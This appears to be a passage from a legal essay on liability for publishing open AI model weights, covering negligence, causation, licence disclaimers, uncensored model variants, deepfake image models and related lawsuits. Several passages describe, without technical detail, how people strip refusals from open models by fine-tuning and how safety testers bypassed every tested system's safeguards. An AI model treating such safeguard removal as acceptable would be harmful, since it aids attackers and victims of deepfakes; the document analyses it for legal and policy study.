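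A closed model is a less convincing substitute. Ramakrishnan reports that the UK AI Security Institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so an attacker might have bypassed a closed model's safeguards and used it instead. But the strongest safeguards took longer to defeat and required more sophisticated attacks, and the model's developer might have noticed and shut down the attacker's account.

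The hospital could reply that the attacker used this company's model, and that a careless company should not escape liability because another careless company's model could have been used to do the same damage. Otherwise two companies that carelessly published equivalent models could each avoid liability by pointing to the other. This kind of argument is familiar in tort law, but its success may depend on whether the other company was also careless. If a careful company had already published an equivalent model, the attacker could have done the same harm even if no one had released a model negligently.

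If courts accept the substitution argument, the first company to publish weights with a new frontier capability would face the greatest risk of liability. Liability would then discourage companies from going first but do little to stop others from following.

The argument also weakens as models improve. In August 2025 the AI Frontiers commentary said that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages," but that is out of date for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic said that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If a company published the weights of a model like that and an amateur used it to break into a hospital, the company could hardly argue that its model had made no difference.

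Judges can also relax the proof of causation they require. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court held that if conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and exactly that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In another case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The court made the defendant pay full damages, although no one could show that a search would have saved the man. On this approach, if the releaser was careless because it never checked what the model could do to a network without its refusals, the attack on the hospital might be enough evidence of causation to reach a jury.

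Such leniency is not guaranteed, and a plaintiff who wins on duty may still face years of argument. In the anthrax case, almost three years after the Florida Supreme Court's decision, the United States (2011) was still asking the trial court to rule in its favour, partly on the ground that its conduct had not in fact caused the death.

### When the attacker's crime breaks the chain

An organisation that carelessly released a model that made an attack possible can still argue that the attacker's crime, not its own conduct, was the proximate cause. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) limits this defence. A crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent.

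If the releaser's only mistake was failing to check whether the model gave dangerous advice about medicines, an attacker's crime of hacking a network would break the chain of causation, because the attack is unrelated to that mistake. But if the mistake was failing to check how well the model could hack once someone had removed its refusals, the attack is what the check was meant to prevent, so the crime would not break the chain. Under section 449, then, a plaintiff who proves that the releaser negligently failed to guard against this kind of attack has also shown most of what proximate cause requires.

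The attacker's fine-tuning also comes between the release and the harm, but it need not change the result. People remove the refusals from open-weight models so often that a releaser can hardly call this unforeseeable. The same would be true if one stranger had altered the model and another had used the altered copy.

A long chain of events can still defeat a claim. SDNY Blog's *Judge Hellerstein Rules United Not Liable for World Trade Center Tower 7* quotes a decision about the September 11 attacks. Terrorists passed a checkpoint in Portland, Maine, flew to Boston, went through another airline's screening and hijacked that airline's plane. They crashed it into one of the towers, whose collapse affected Tower 7. The judge held that United Airlines could not have been expected to anticipate this sequence, and cited New York's highest court on the danger of "potentially limitless liability."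 He treated this as a question of duty, but a defendant could make the same argument about proximate cause. The hospital in the example has a much stronger case because it is the direct target of the attack. If its ambulances had gone to another hospital, which then became so crowded that a patient died, that patient's family would have a harder case.

Courts also disagree about whether a judge or a jury should decide proximate cause. In the fertiliser case, the appeals court held that the manufacturers had not proximately caused the bombing and that the trial judge was right to rule that way without a jury. In the Florida anthrax case, Anstead left proximate cause to depend on the facts that emerged in the trial court. The hospital would much prefer to sue where judges follow the Florida approach.

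### If the model is a product

The hospital might add a product liability claim to try to win without proving carelessness, but it would first have to persuade the court that a model is a product. A court in Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling. Other courts have disagreed about whether ordinary software is a product. A Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In 2023, a California trial court decided that social media platforms are not products, although it allowed negligence claims against them to continue.

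Ramakrishnan argues that even if a model is a product, product liability may not reach an organisation that gives it away. The law covers those who sell or distribute products commercially, and a university that publishes weights purely for research almost certainly does neither. But under the Restatement's rules on product liability, someone who gives products away to promote their use, or to promote another commercial activity, can count as a commercial distributor. For example, a company that sells computing power might publish a free model to increase demand for it. Ramakrishnan considers it arguable, though not entirely clear, that such a release would count. Negligence covers both the university and the company, because it does not depend on a sale or a business motive.

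A developer that stops selling access to its model and publishes the weights to reduce its liability would usually still hope to profit from the release in some way. If courts treat models as products, that hope could be enough to keep the developer within product liability. Organisations that never ran a paid service would be the most likely to fall outside it.

Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but Ramakrishnan warns that hobbyists could then be liable too. Everyone in a defective product's chain of distribution can be liable for the injuries it causes. If product liability covered a university's free release, it would presumably also cover a free application that a hobbyist built on the model, even though the hobbyist had much less chance of finding the defect.

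Product liability also fits the hospital's complaint poorly. Under one common test, California jurors weigh the benefits of a product's design against its risks and consider whether a safer design was feasible. Enough fine-tuning seems to defeat any safeguard, so the hospital might have no safer design to propose unless it could show that filtering the training data would have worked. Its real objection is to the decision to publish, or to publish without proper tests, and negligence deals with such decisions directly. The releaser would also argue that the attacker had made a substantial modification, a change large enough in law to shift some or all of the liability to whoever made it. The hospital would answer that safeguards so easy to remove were themselves a defect.

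### Should open release be exempt?

Open-source software has long escaped tort liability in practice. In *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) attributes this partly to the ideals and licence terms of open-source communities, and partly to the difficulty of suing contributors, who are often unpaid and anonymous. Many people assume that open AI models are protected in the same way.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that tort law has no exemption for models released for free and that courts should not create one. In his view, such an exemption would revive charitable immunity, the discredited theory that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do. His earlier article compares free code to donated food and blood. Choi notes that at common law, donors whose food makes someone ill are not excused because they gave it away, although legislatures have since given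 donors limited protection. Likewise, he argues, the public benefits of a free model do not remove the reasons for requiring its developer to take care.

This argument is strong against a releaser whose only defence is that it charged nothing, and even stronger against a company that released the model to win business. But it does not fully answer the releaser in the hospital case. Tainted food itself injures the people who eat it, whereas a criminal who altered the model injured the hospital. So the releaser can accept everything Choi says about charity and still rely on the fertiliser case.

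Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, agrees that openness should not excuse negligence. Atkinson, a former lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, would exempt only nonprofit scientific research. To qualify, an institution would have to limit access to verified researchers at nonprofits and forbid commercial use. The exemption would not protect the release in the hospital's case, because anyone may download an open-weight model.

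The better argument for limiting a releaser's duty is that it cannot predict or insure against what strangers will do. According to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models by August 2025. California's highest court has refused to hold makers of non-defective components liable for the dangers of finished products, partly because it doubted that they could insure against "unknowable risks." A releaser could make the same argument about future modifications of its model. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may need to narrow the duty in many situations, but he rejects the view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Andrew Ng among others, that developers should never be liable for what people do with their underlying models.

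Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, is more worried about liability in general. He notes that American vaccines, rocket launches and internet services all developed behind legal limits on liability. He would keep the protection that ordinary software has in practice, but is less sure about AI. His most original proposal is to have AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and their business customers, in return for protecting the developers from tort claims. That would not help the hospital, which never dealt with the releaser, and an anonymous attacker is unlikely to agree to pay for the damage. Ball himself says the scheme would probably not cover catastrophic risks. He also suggests protecting developers from lawsuits if they followed industry best practices, a compromise that fits open release better.

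Garcia and colleagues propose something similar for open models. Under their proposal, the law would pursue the people who misuse a general-purpose model where developers or deployers can't feasibly prevent the misuse. A developer would meet its duty of care if its model passed testing and certification before release. A developer that chose not to certify its model would be strictly liable for the reasonably foreseeable harm it caused, which is a harsher standard than negligence. The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* also recommends liability shields, with protection that varies by risk.

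A shield that depends on testing would preserve the incentive that liability gives developers to take precautions, while a ruling that releasers owe no duty would remove it. Under a no-duty rule, a company that spent $20 million on precautions would have the same protection as one that spent nothing. Developers would also have more reason to switch to open release, because publishing the weights would end their exposure to negligence suits over misuse. The testing-based shield would still give careful releasers some of the predictability they want.

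Much would depend on who wrote the conditions. Ball warns that legal limits on liability tend to erode, and a standard based on the practices of closed developers could exclude open models from the start. If it required a company to monitor users' accounts or be able to withdraw a model, no open-weight release could qualify. The conditions would have to be steps that a developer can complete before publishing the weights, such as testing the model after hostile fine-tuning and giving hospitals time to patch their systems.

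## What open-source licence disclaimers can and cannot exclude

An organisation that publishes weights usually attaches a licence, which permits people to copy and change the files. The licence normally contains a disclaimer, in which the releaser declines to promise that the model works and denies liability for harm. The disclaimer gives the releaser good protection against claims by businesses that download the model, much less against claims by consumers, and none against claims by third parties, such as a hospital that never downloaded the model. A developer therefore cannot end its liability just by attaching a disclaimer.

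### Four licences

Two common licences are older than today's AI models. The MIT License, which the standard catalogue SPDX reproduces as *MIT License*, is 171 words long, according to Mitchell (2016), *The MIT License, Line by Line*. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* is longer and dates from 2004. OpenAI chose it for gpt-oss-120b.

Other developers write their own licences. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) comes with a separate acceptable use policy. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, stayed close to the MIT wording in its licence for Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

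| Licence | Promises about quality | Damages excluded | Who must reimburse the releaser | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | All | Nobody | None |
| Apache 2.0 | None, unless the law requires them | All damages owed to the user, unless the law requires otherwise | Redistributors that offer their own warranty, for claims this causes | None |
| Llama 4 | None, unless the law requires them | Lost profits, and indirect or punitive damages | Any user, for strangers' claims over its use or distribution | A long list of banned uses |
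| Kimi K3 | None | All | Nobody | Users must obey the law, and some large businesses need a separate agreement |

The promises in the second column are warranties. Sales law can add some warranties, such as fitness for ordinary use, even when the seller has promised nothing. All four licences offer the software "as is" to prevent this. But a negligence claim does not depend on a broken promise, so the releaser relies on the exclusion of damages to defend against it.

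### A company that downloaded the model

Suppose a company downloads a model and uses it to build an app that answers questions about medicines. The model has a fault that its releaser carelessly missed, so users sometimes get the answer that they can drive after taking a strong sedative. A customer follows this advice and crashes, injuring herself and a cyclist. The company withdraws the app and loses $3 million in sales.

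The company has the weakest claim of the three. Meta's terms apply to anyone who clicks "I Accept" or uses the model. The MIT and Kimi licences have no acceptance step, but a court would probably hold that a business relying on the permission also accepted its conditions. All four licences exclude liability for lost sales, and negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss anyway.

The differences in wording matter more if the model, acting as an agent, wipes the company's own servers. The repair cost is arguably direct damage, which the MIT licence excludes but Meta's Llama licence does not. Courts also tend to read waivers narrowly, and some require clear language before applying one to the defendant's own negligence. The Apache and Llama licences use the word "negligence," while the MIT and Kimi licences refer only to "tort."

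The law limits what a releaser can exclude, however clear the wording. California law governs the Llama licence, and section 1668 of the state's Civil Code bars contracts that excuse fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court refused to let a liability waiver cover gross negligence. A mother had signed the waiver so that her disabled 14-year-old daughter could attend a city camp, where the girl drowned. The court described gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary standards of conduct. The Apache Software Foundation's licence allows for such rules, giving "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as examples of what the law may not let a contributor exclude.

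A releaser that tested its model properly but overlooked one kind of bad advice would probably not have been grossly negligent. The app company would have a better case if the releaser's own staff had found the fault and managers had published the weights anyway.

The company could also argue that the disclaimer is unconscionable, which in California means that the parties reached the agreement unfairly and that its terms are excessively one-sided. Users cannot negotiate the terms of these licences. The Apache and Llama licences also make users "solely responsible" for judging whether the model suits their purpose, but *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that those who adapt a model may know too little about it to identify the risks. A court would probably still enforce the disclaimer, because the company paid nothing, could have chosen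 another model, and could have tested this one on questions about sedatives.

### A customer of that company

The customer is in a better position because she probably never agreed to the releaser's terms. If the app runs on the company's servers, she has not received a copy of the model or its licence.

If the app puts the model on the customer's phone, Meta can argue that its licence terms bind her. They apply to anyone "using" any part of Llama, and they exempt people who receive it inside a finished product only from the rules for very large businesses, which implies that the other rules apply to them. But a court would ask whether she had fair notice of the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court applying California law held that users did not accept the terms of free software by clicking a download button when they would have seen those terms only by scrolling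 below it. Meta requires companies to display "Built with Llama" on their product or its website, but a customer who saw that label would hardly learn from it that she had given up a right to sue.

Her injury also matters because, under the Restatement's product liability rules, a disclaimer does not defeat a claim that a new product injured someone. This helps her only if the model counts as a product and the releaser as a commercial distributor, both of which are uncertain. For negligence, the main precedent is *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), in which the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital required from its patients. The court considered, among other things, how badly people needed the service and whether they could pay more for protection against carelessness. Advice about medicines is more like hospital care than a game is, but she could have asked a pharmacist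 instead. California courts enforce many waivers for gyms and sports.

Consumer statutes may override a disclaimer that a user agreed to. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act voids any waiver of the rights it gives consumers. It covers sales and leases, so it would be more useful against an app company that charged the user than against whoever released the model for free. Legislatures can go further, as the proposed federal AI LEAD Act would by banning liability waivers, and as European product liability law does by barring companies from excluding liability to injured people by contract.

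### A bystander who accepted nothing

The cyclist never used the app or accepted the licence. A contract can take away only the rights of people who agreed to it, so the releaser and the app company can't agree between themselves that he may not sue. The MIT exclusion extends to "any claim," but it doesn't bind him. The Apache exclusion doesn't cover him even on its own wording, because it limits only liability "to You," meaning someone who uses the permissions in the licence.

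Many courts once held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its direct buyers, so a person injured by a product bought through a dealer often could not sue the manufacturer. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel although he had bought the car from a dealer. The court based Buick's duty on the foreseeable danger rather than a contract, and other states followed. A developer that releases model weights today therefore cannot use its contracts with other people to escape a duty to an injured person who never agreed to them.

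Like the cyclist, the hospital would still have to prove duty, carelessness and causation, but the licence would give the releaser no defence. This matters for a developer switching from closed to open release, because the worst harms from frontier capabilities would fall mostly on people who had never accepted any terms. A closed developer can already use its terms of service to disclaim warranties and limit its liability to customers, as OpenAI does. An open licence therefore adds little to the protection the developer already has, and does not protect it against claims from anyone who has not accepted the licence.

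A licence can make someone else reimburse the releaser. Meta requires Llama users to cover any third party's claim "arising out of or related to" their use or distribution of the model. If the cyclist won $5 million from Meta, Meta would have to pay the cyclist first and could then try to recover the money from the app company. If the app company had only $200,000, Meta would bear the remaining $4.8 million.

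Meta might not recover even from a rich company. California courts are reluctant to read a general promise of this kind as covering the protected party's own active negligence, and Meta's clause does not mention Meta's negligence, which is what the cyclist would allege. Meta also leaves the reimbursement promise out of its list of sections that remain in force after it terminates a licence. A user whose licence Meta had terminated for misuse could argue that the promise had ended too, at least for later claims.

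### What a ban on misuse achieves

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits creating malicious code, developing weapons, operating critical infrastructure and removing the model's safety measures. The MIT and Apache licences contain no such rules. Someone can train gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and still comply with its Apache licence, as long as they keep the required notices and mark the files they changed. The copyright permission in that licence is irrevocable.

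In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) think that "badLlama," a version of Llama without safeguards such as refusals, plausibly violates Meta's licence. They report that a determined bad actor can remove such safeguards for less than $200. Meta can terminate the modifier's licence, and the modifier must then delete the model. But Meta has to know who the modifier is, and people who have downloaded the altered copy can keep using it.

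Copyright law might give Meta a stronger claim. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that someone who ignored the conditions of an open-source licence for model-railway software could be infringing copyright. Infringement can make it easier to get a court order. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a computer produces them during training. Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on contract, and a person who got the weights from a pseudonymous upload may never have seen Meta's terms.

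Licence terms work better on identifiable companies with legal departments. Nobel and colleagues list Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash among Llama's users, and firms like these have good reason to follow the policy. Moonshot AI directs its restrictions at such businesses. A company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. According to the newsletter Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds that figure. Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot can easily find these sellers and could use the separate agreements to demand safeguards as well as money. It has no comparable leverage over an attacker who runs the model privately.

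Even users who want to comply can breach vague licence terms. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether the licence conditions of an earlier Kimi model would apply to a developer who used it only to clean training data for another model. He called the spread of modified licences "a quagmire of legal noncompliance." Under Meta's policy, a water company that uses Llama to sort security alerts might similarly wonder whether this counts as "operation of critical infrastructure."

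### Does the ban show that the releaser foresaw the misuse?

If Meta were the releaser in the hospital's case, the hospital could use Meta's policy as evidence against it. The attacker removed the model's refusals and then used the model to disable computers. Meta's policy prohibits both acts, so Meta could hardly claim that it hadn't thought of them.

The policy would not prove much more than that. It also prohibits spam, fake reviews and practising a profession without a licence, so a jury could see it as a lawyer's list of everything that might go wrong. It does not show that Meta knew Llama was good at hacking, or how likely an attack was. The hospital would learn more about both from test results and internal warnings. Foreseeability also depends on what a reasonable developer would have expected, so a developer would gain little by deleting the list.

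A releaser can reveal what it expects without writing a policy. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking data used in training before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. This suggests that Moonshot foresaw attacks, but it is also evidence of care, because less training on hacking may make the model less useful to attackers. A written ban does almost nothing to stop an anonymous attacker, so a jury should give a releaser much less credit for a ban than for reducing the data.

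### Why open-source developers have rarely faced suits

Defenders of disclaimers can point to decades of successful open-source software. According to Nobel and colleagues, Linux, an operating system that volunteers and companies develop together, runs most of the world's computers. Few people would give away code if they could lose their house over a mistake. A business that wants a warranty can buy one; the Apache licence, for example, expressly lets redistributors charge for warranties and support.

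Disclaimers probably helped protect developers from claims by business users, but they can't explain why strangers rarely sued, because strangers were never bound by them. Better explanations are that unpaid and often anonymous contributors are hard to sue, that software failures often cause only financial loss, and that there is usually a richer company to sue.

In the 2017 Equifax breach, for example, attackers got into the American credit-reporting company through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free program under the Apache licence, and took data on about 147 million people. Most of those people had never agreed to the licence. The litigation nevertheless centred on Equifax, which had failed to install a fix that the Struts developers had published two months before the break-in. In 2019 Equifax agreed to a settlement of up to $700 million. Equifax's money and carelessness explain the focus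 on it much better than the wording of the licence does.

The open-source record is therefore a fair guide to cases like the medicines app, where the company deploying the model is easy to find and may have money, but a poor guide to the attack on the hospital, where the only identifiable defendant is the releaser, which may be as rich as Meta. Open weights also have no close equivalent to the patch that Equifax ignored. Nobel and colleagues explain that outsiders without the training data often cannot trace a model's fault to its source or correct it thoroughly, so they may have to ask the original developer to do so.

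## Anonymous modifiers of language and image models

The modifiers in the bookkeeping and hospital examples are invented, but real ones have left a large public record on model-hosting sites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" language models, which answer requests that ordinary models refuse, among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. They averaged about 15,000 downloads each. A few very popular models raise that average, since even the tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million downloads. One person may also download the same file many times.

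*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a later study, counted altered models separately from copies of them. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort the results. The firm found 3,471 models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, made to run on ordinary computers. These figures are approximate because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, the firm counted pages on the site rather than distinct sets of weights, and it did not search Chinese hosts or private channels.

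### Who removes the safeguards

At least 1,055 accounts produced the original uncensored models, and 61% of them published only one. But three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One of these takes public requests and describes itself as a team. Another belongs to a student in Cyprus and hosts more than 26,000 models, only 6% of them uncensored. Only 24% of producers also make compressed copies, so the person who removed a model's safeguards and the person who supplied an attacker's file may well be strangers.

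Some participants are businesses that an injured person could at least find. One is Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models. It commissioned changes to a model by the French company Mistral so that the model would refuse very few requests. Other people then published 73 compressed copies of the modified version.

Many modifiers probably mean no harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or writing malware. The others had uses that could be innocent or harmful, such as general chat and document processing. A jury could hardly call every removal of safeguards careless, since a novelist or a security tester may have a good reason to want a model that doesn't refuse.

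Removing safeguards once required some understanding of how a language model works internally, but in late 2025 a free program reduced the job to a single command. The average number of new original modified models rose from about 89 a month before the program's release to about 338 a month afterwards. The number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055 over the same period.

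### Deepfakes on demand

The best-documented misuse of altered models is the creation of sexual images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how easily anyone can get a model that depicts a particular person. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by their uploaders on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five of these models were small add-on files that change what a base model such as Stable Diffusion produces.

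The researchers then took 15,349 of the more popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. From the names and descriptions, they judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict real people, and 96% of those depicted women. According to uploaders and online tutorials, making such a variant takes as few as 20 pictures of the person, 15 minutes and a powerful home computer. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

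For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so their figures show how many of these models exist but not how people used them. Only 77 of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude," while almost 5,000 had the tag "sexy." Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid more explicit labels. The number of victims also cannot be calculated from the 14.9 million downloads, because a single file can produce thousands of images or none.

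As with language models, a few people had contributed far more than most. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of those had uploaded only one model, while a single account had uploaded 975. Civitai let users tip uploaders, but tips for all 34,439 models totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model.

### Suing users and website operators

Courts can punish people who make fake sexual images once those people are identified. In 2024 a Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nude images of girls at their school, but Fortune (2024) noted that the tool they used was still online. In the United States, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok, its closed model, to make sexual images of adults and minors. Police had already arrested him, and Riverfront Times thought xAI had probably sued him only because he was facing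 criminal charges.

People who make money from such images are also easier to find. In January 2026, three women in Arizona sued three named men and 50 unnamed defendants. They allege that the men turned the women's Instagram photographs into pornography and sold courses in AI image-making for $24.95 a month, according to AI Law Wiki's *News AI ModelForge Instagram Lawsuit 2026*.

The largest such effort began in August 2024, when David Chiu, San Francisco's City Attorney, sued the operators of 16 popular "nudification" websites, which turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) attributes the spread of these sites to adapted open-source image models. The city sued the operators, who are in the United States, Britain, Estonia, Spain and China, and 50 people whose names it did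 not know, but not the companies that released the models.

One operator, Briver LLC of New Mexico, agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and never to run an AI nudifier site again. By February 2026, an Illinois man had also settled, and Chiu expected default judgments against three foreign companies for failing to respond to the lawsuit. His office was still trying to deliver the lawsuit to a man in China. Chiu told Mantzarlis that eleven sites had shut down, at least in California (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

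Briver's $100,000 penalty was probably a weak deterrent, since the sites named in the suit had received hundreds of millions of visits in a year and many charged their users. It was a civil penalty paid to the city, so it compensated none of the women. The closures did more good, and the city relied partly on companies outside the lawsuit to achieve them. San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) credits some of the firms that register website addresses with helping to take sites down.

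Chiu has since put pressure on other companies that help people reach these tools. In July 2026 he demanded that Apple remove eight apps from its store and that Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026).

Legislatures have acted against the tools as well. Minnesota has banned nudification apps. In Britain, a bill introduced in 2025 would make it a crime to deal in AI models optimised for making child sexual abuse images, according to Williams and colleagues. A prosecutor could prove what the altered model was made for without having to trace any particular image to it, which is one of the main problems in a civil suit.

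### The suit against the releaser of Stable Diffusion

A lawsuit in California tests whether a releaser can be liable for what other people do with its model. Three Tennessee teenagers had sued xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, over sexual images that someone made from their photographs. In July 2026 they added Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes their allegation that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools." The teenagers' claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

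The plaintiffs have a promising argument that Stability AI was careless. In 2022 the company said it had filtered sexual content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2. Some users objected, and that version was much less popular than the ones before and after it. The plaintiffs say the company then dropped the restriction to win users back. Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms representing them, says they also allege that the company trained early versions on a dataset known to contain images of child abuse. Stability AI says that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong."

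These plaintiffs can point to a safer design that Stability AI had already released, whereas the hospital in the earlier example would struggle to propose one for the model that injured it. The company might answer that filtering made the model worse at generating legitimate images of people, and a jury would then have to decide whether avoiding that loss justified the risk to children.

Causation may be harder to prove. If the app used a version from before the filter, Stability AI's later decision to drop the filter did not affect these plaintiffs, and they would have to rely on the allegation about the early training data. This is a real possibility because old releases and altered versions keep circulating after a developer adds safeguards, as the San Francisco complaint points out. If someone altered the model before it reached the app, Stability AI could also blame the modifier.

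The case was still at an early stage in late August 2026, when two law firms were asking to lead the litigation, according to *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (O'Brien, 2026).

The same lawsuit shows that a plaintiff can learn much more about someone's use of a closed model. A woman who joined the suit in July alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from one childhood photograph. She says SpaceXAI reported him only once and would not give investigators the internet address he had used. Stability AI would have had no such record of someone using a downloaded model.

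But her case also suggests that abusers don't always prefer open models. Her lawyer says police told her that the stepfather chose Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other models. According to another complaint, which ABA Journal describes, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X in nine days, and between 41% and 65% of them contained sexualised content. Nobody can make a similar count of images that people generate privately on their own computers.

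### Finding a modifier and collecting damages

Suppose a woman discovers that a stranger has uploaded a model of her to Civitai and that someone has used it to make sexual images. She can sue the uploader as "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the account's records from Civitai. California courts would first require some evidence that her claim had merit, because the law also protects anonymous speech. If Civitai had only an email address and some IP addresses, she would then have to subpoena the companies that issued them. She might pay her lawyers for several months' work and still not know whom to sue.

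San Francisco's experience suggests that identifying anonymous modifiers would be difficult. The city took seven months to identify some of the site owners, even though it had professional investigators and the sites took payments from customers. A hobbyist who gives away a modified model leaves fewer traces than a site that charges its users.

If the uploader lives abroad, she must have the lawsuit delivered there under rules that can add months. If the uploader ignores it, a court may give her a default judgment, but she would usually need a court in the uploader's country to enforce it. Many countries refuse to enforce a judgment against someone who was never present in the country that issued it and took no part in the case. They also often refuse to collect another government's penalties, which could make it hard for San Francisco to collect from its defendants in Britain and Estonia.

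Even a modifier who lives nearby is likely to be unable to pay a court judgment. Tips of four cents per model show that most uploaders weren't earning enough from this activity to pay damages, though they don't show how much money the uploaders have. The student in Cyprus is easier to identify than most, but presumably couldn't pay the damages from an attack on a hospital.

The woman must also prove which copy produced the images. Chiu told Mantzarlis that it is "almost impossible to determine what website generated the images." A website's operator may know which model it runs, but that model may have passed through several hands. 10a Labs could not identify the original model for about 6% of its pages. The Tennessee plaintiffs have an advantage because they know about the app on the perpetrator's phone. Many victims will get such evidence only if the police seize someone's device.

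California law offers one possible way around the problem of identifying the source. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women who said they had tumours because their mothers had taken the drug DES sued drug companies, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each company in proportion to its share of the market, provided the companies they sued together held a substantial share.

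A deepfake victim could argue, by a weak analogy, that Stability AI and other releasers of image models should likewise pay in proportion to their models' popularity. The drug companies made DES to the same formula, whereas image models differ in how readily they produce sexual content. Downloads are also a poor measure of a model's share of the harm. Dividing liability this way would punish a company that had filtered its training data along with one that had not, giving neither much reason to filter.

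### Is the host a better target?

A host is much easier to sue than an uploader. It has an address and often money, and it can remove a file. In the United States, however, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects many online services by barring courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

A file of weights is arguably user-posted information of the kind section 230 covers. If courts agree, a claim that Hugging Face carelessly left a dangerous model online would probably fail. It might fail even if Hugging Face had been warned about the model, because courts have long applied section 230 to services that ignored complaints about what users had posted. Someone could object that weights are more like a machine than a message, and that a victim is complaining about what the machine does. Apparently no court has decided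 whether section 230 covers weights.

The law has exceptions, including one for intellectual property. Hugging Face is therefore a defendant in a copyright suit over about 104,000 car photographs, alongside Stability AI, Runway AI and DeviantArt. In October 2026, those three asked the court to dismiss the claims against them, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

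The same exception might let the woman in the example sue the host for violating her right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's likeness. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated this right as intellectual property. But in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law. She might therefore have a claim in Pennsylvania that she would not have in California.

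Section 230 also doesn't protect a service from liability for information it helped to create. This is a greater danger for Civitai than for a site that merely stores files, because Civitai has let users offer payment for the content they want. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reported that researchers at Stanford and Indiana universities found most of these requests were for add-on files that make models produce new kinds of content. Civitai would probably not lose its protection for running a general-purpose request system. A court might deny protection to a host that had encouraged requests for sexual images of real women, or had generated such images on its own computers.

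Plaintiffs have won large sums from sites that host abusive images. In August 2026 the companies behind Pornhub agreed to pay $120 million to settle claims by survivors of child sex trafficking and sexual abuse, according to Law360's *Pornhub To Pay $120M To End Child Abuse Content Cases*. Those plaintiffs could say that the site had shown recordings of crimes against them. A model host stores models that can produce abusive images but may never do so, which makes it harder to link the host to a particular victim.

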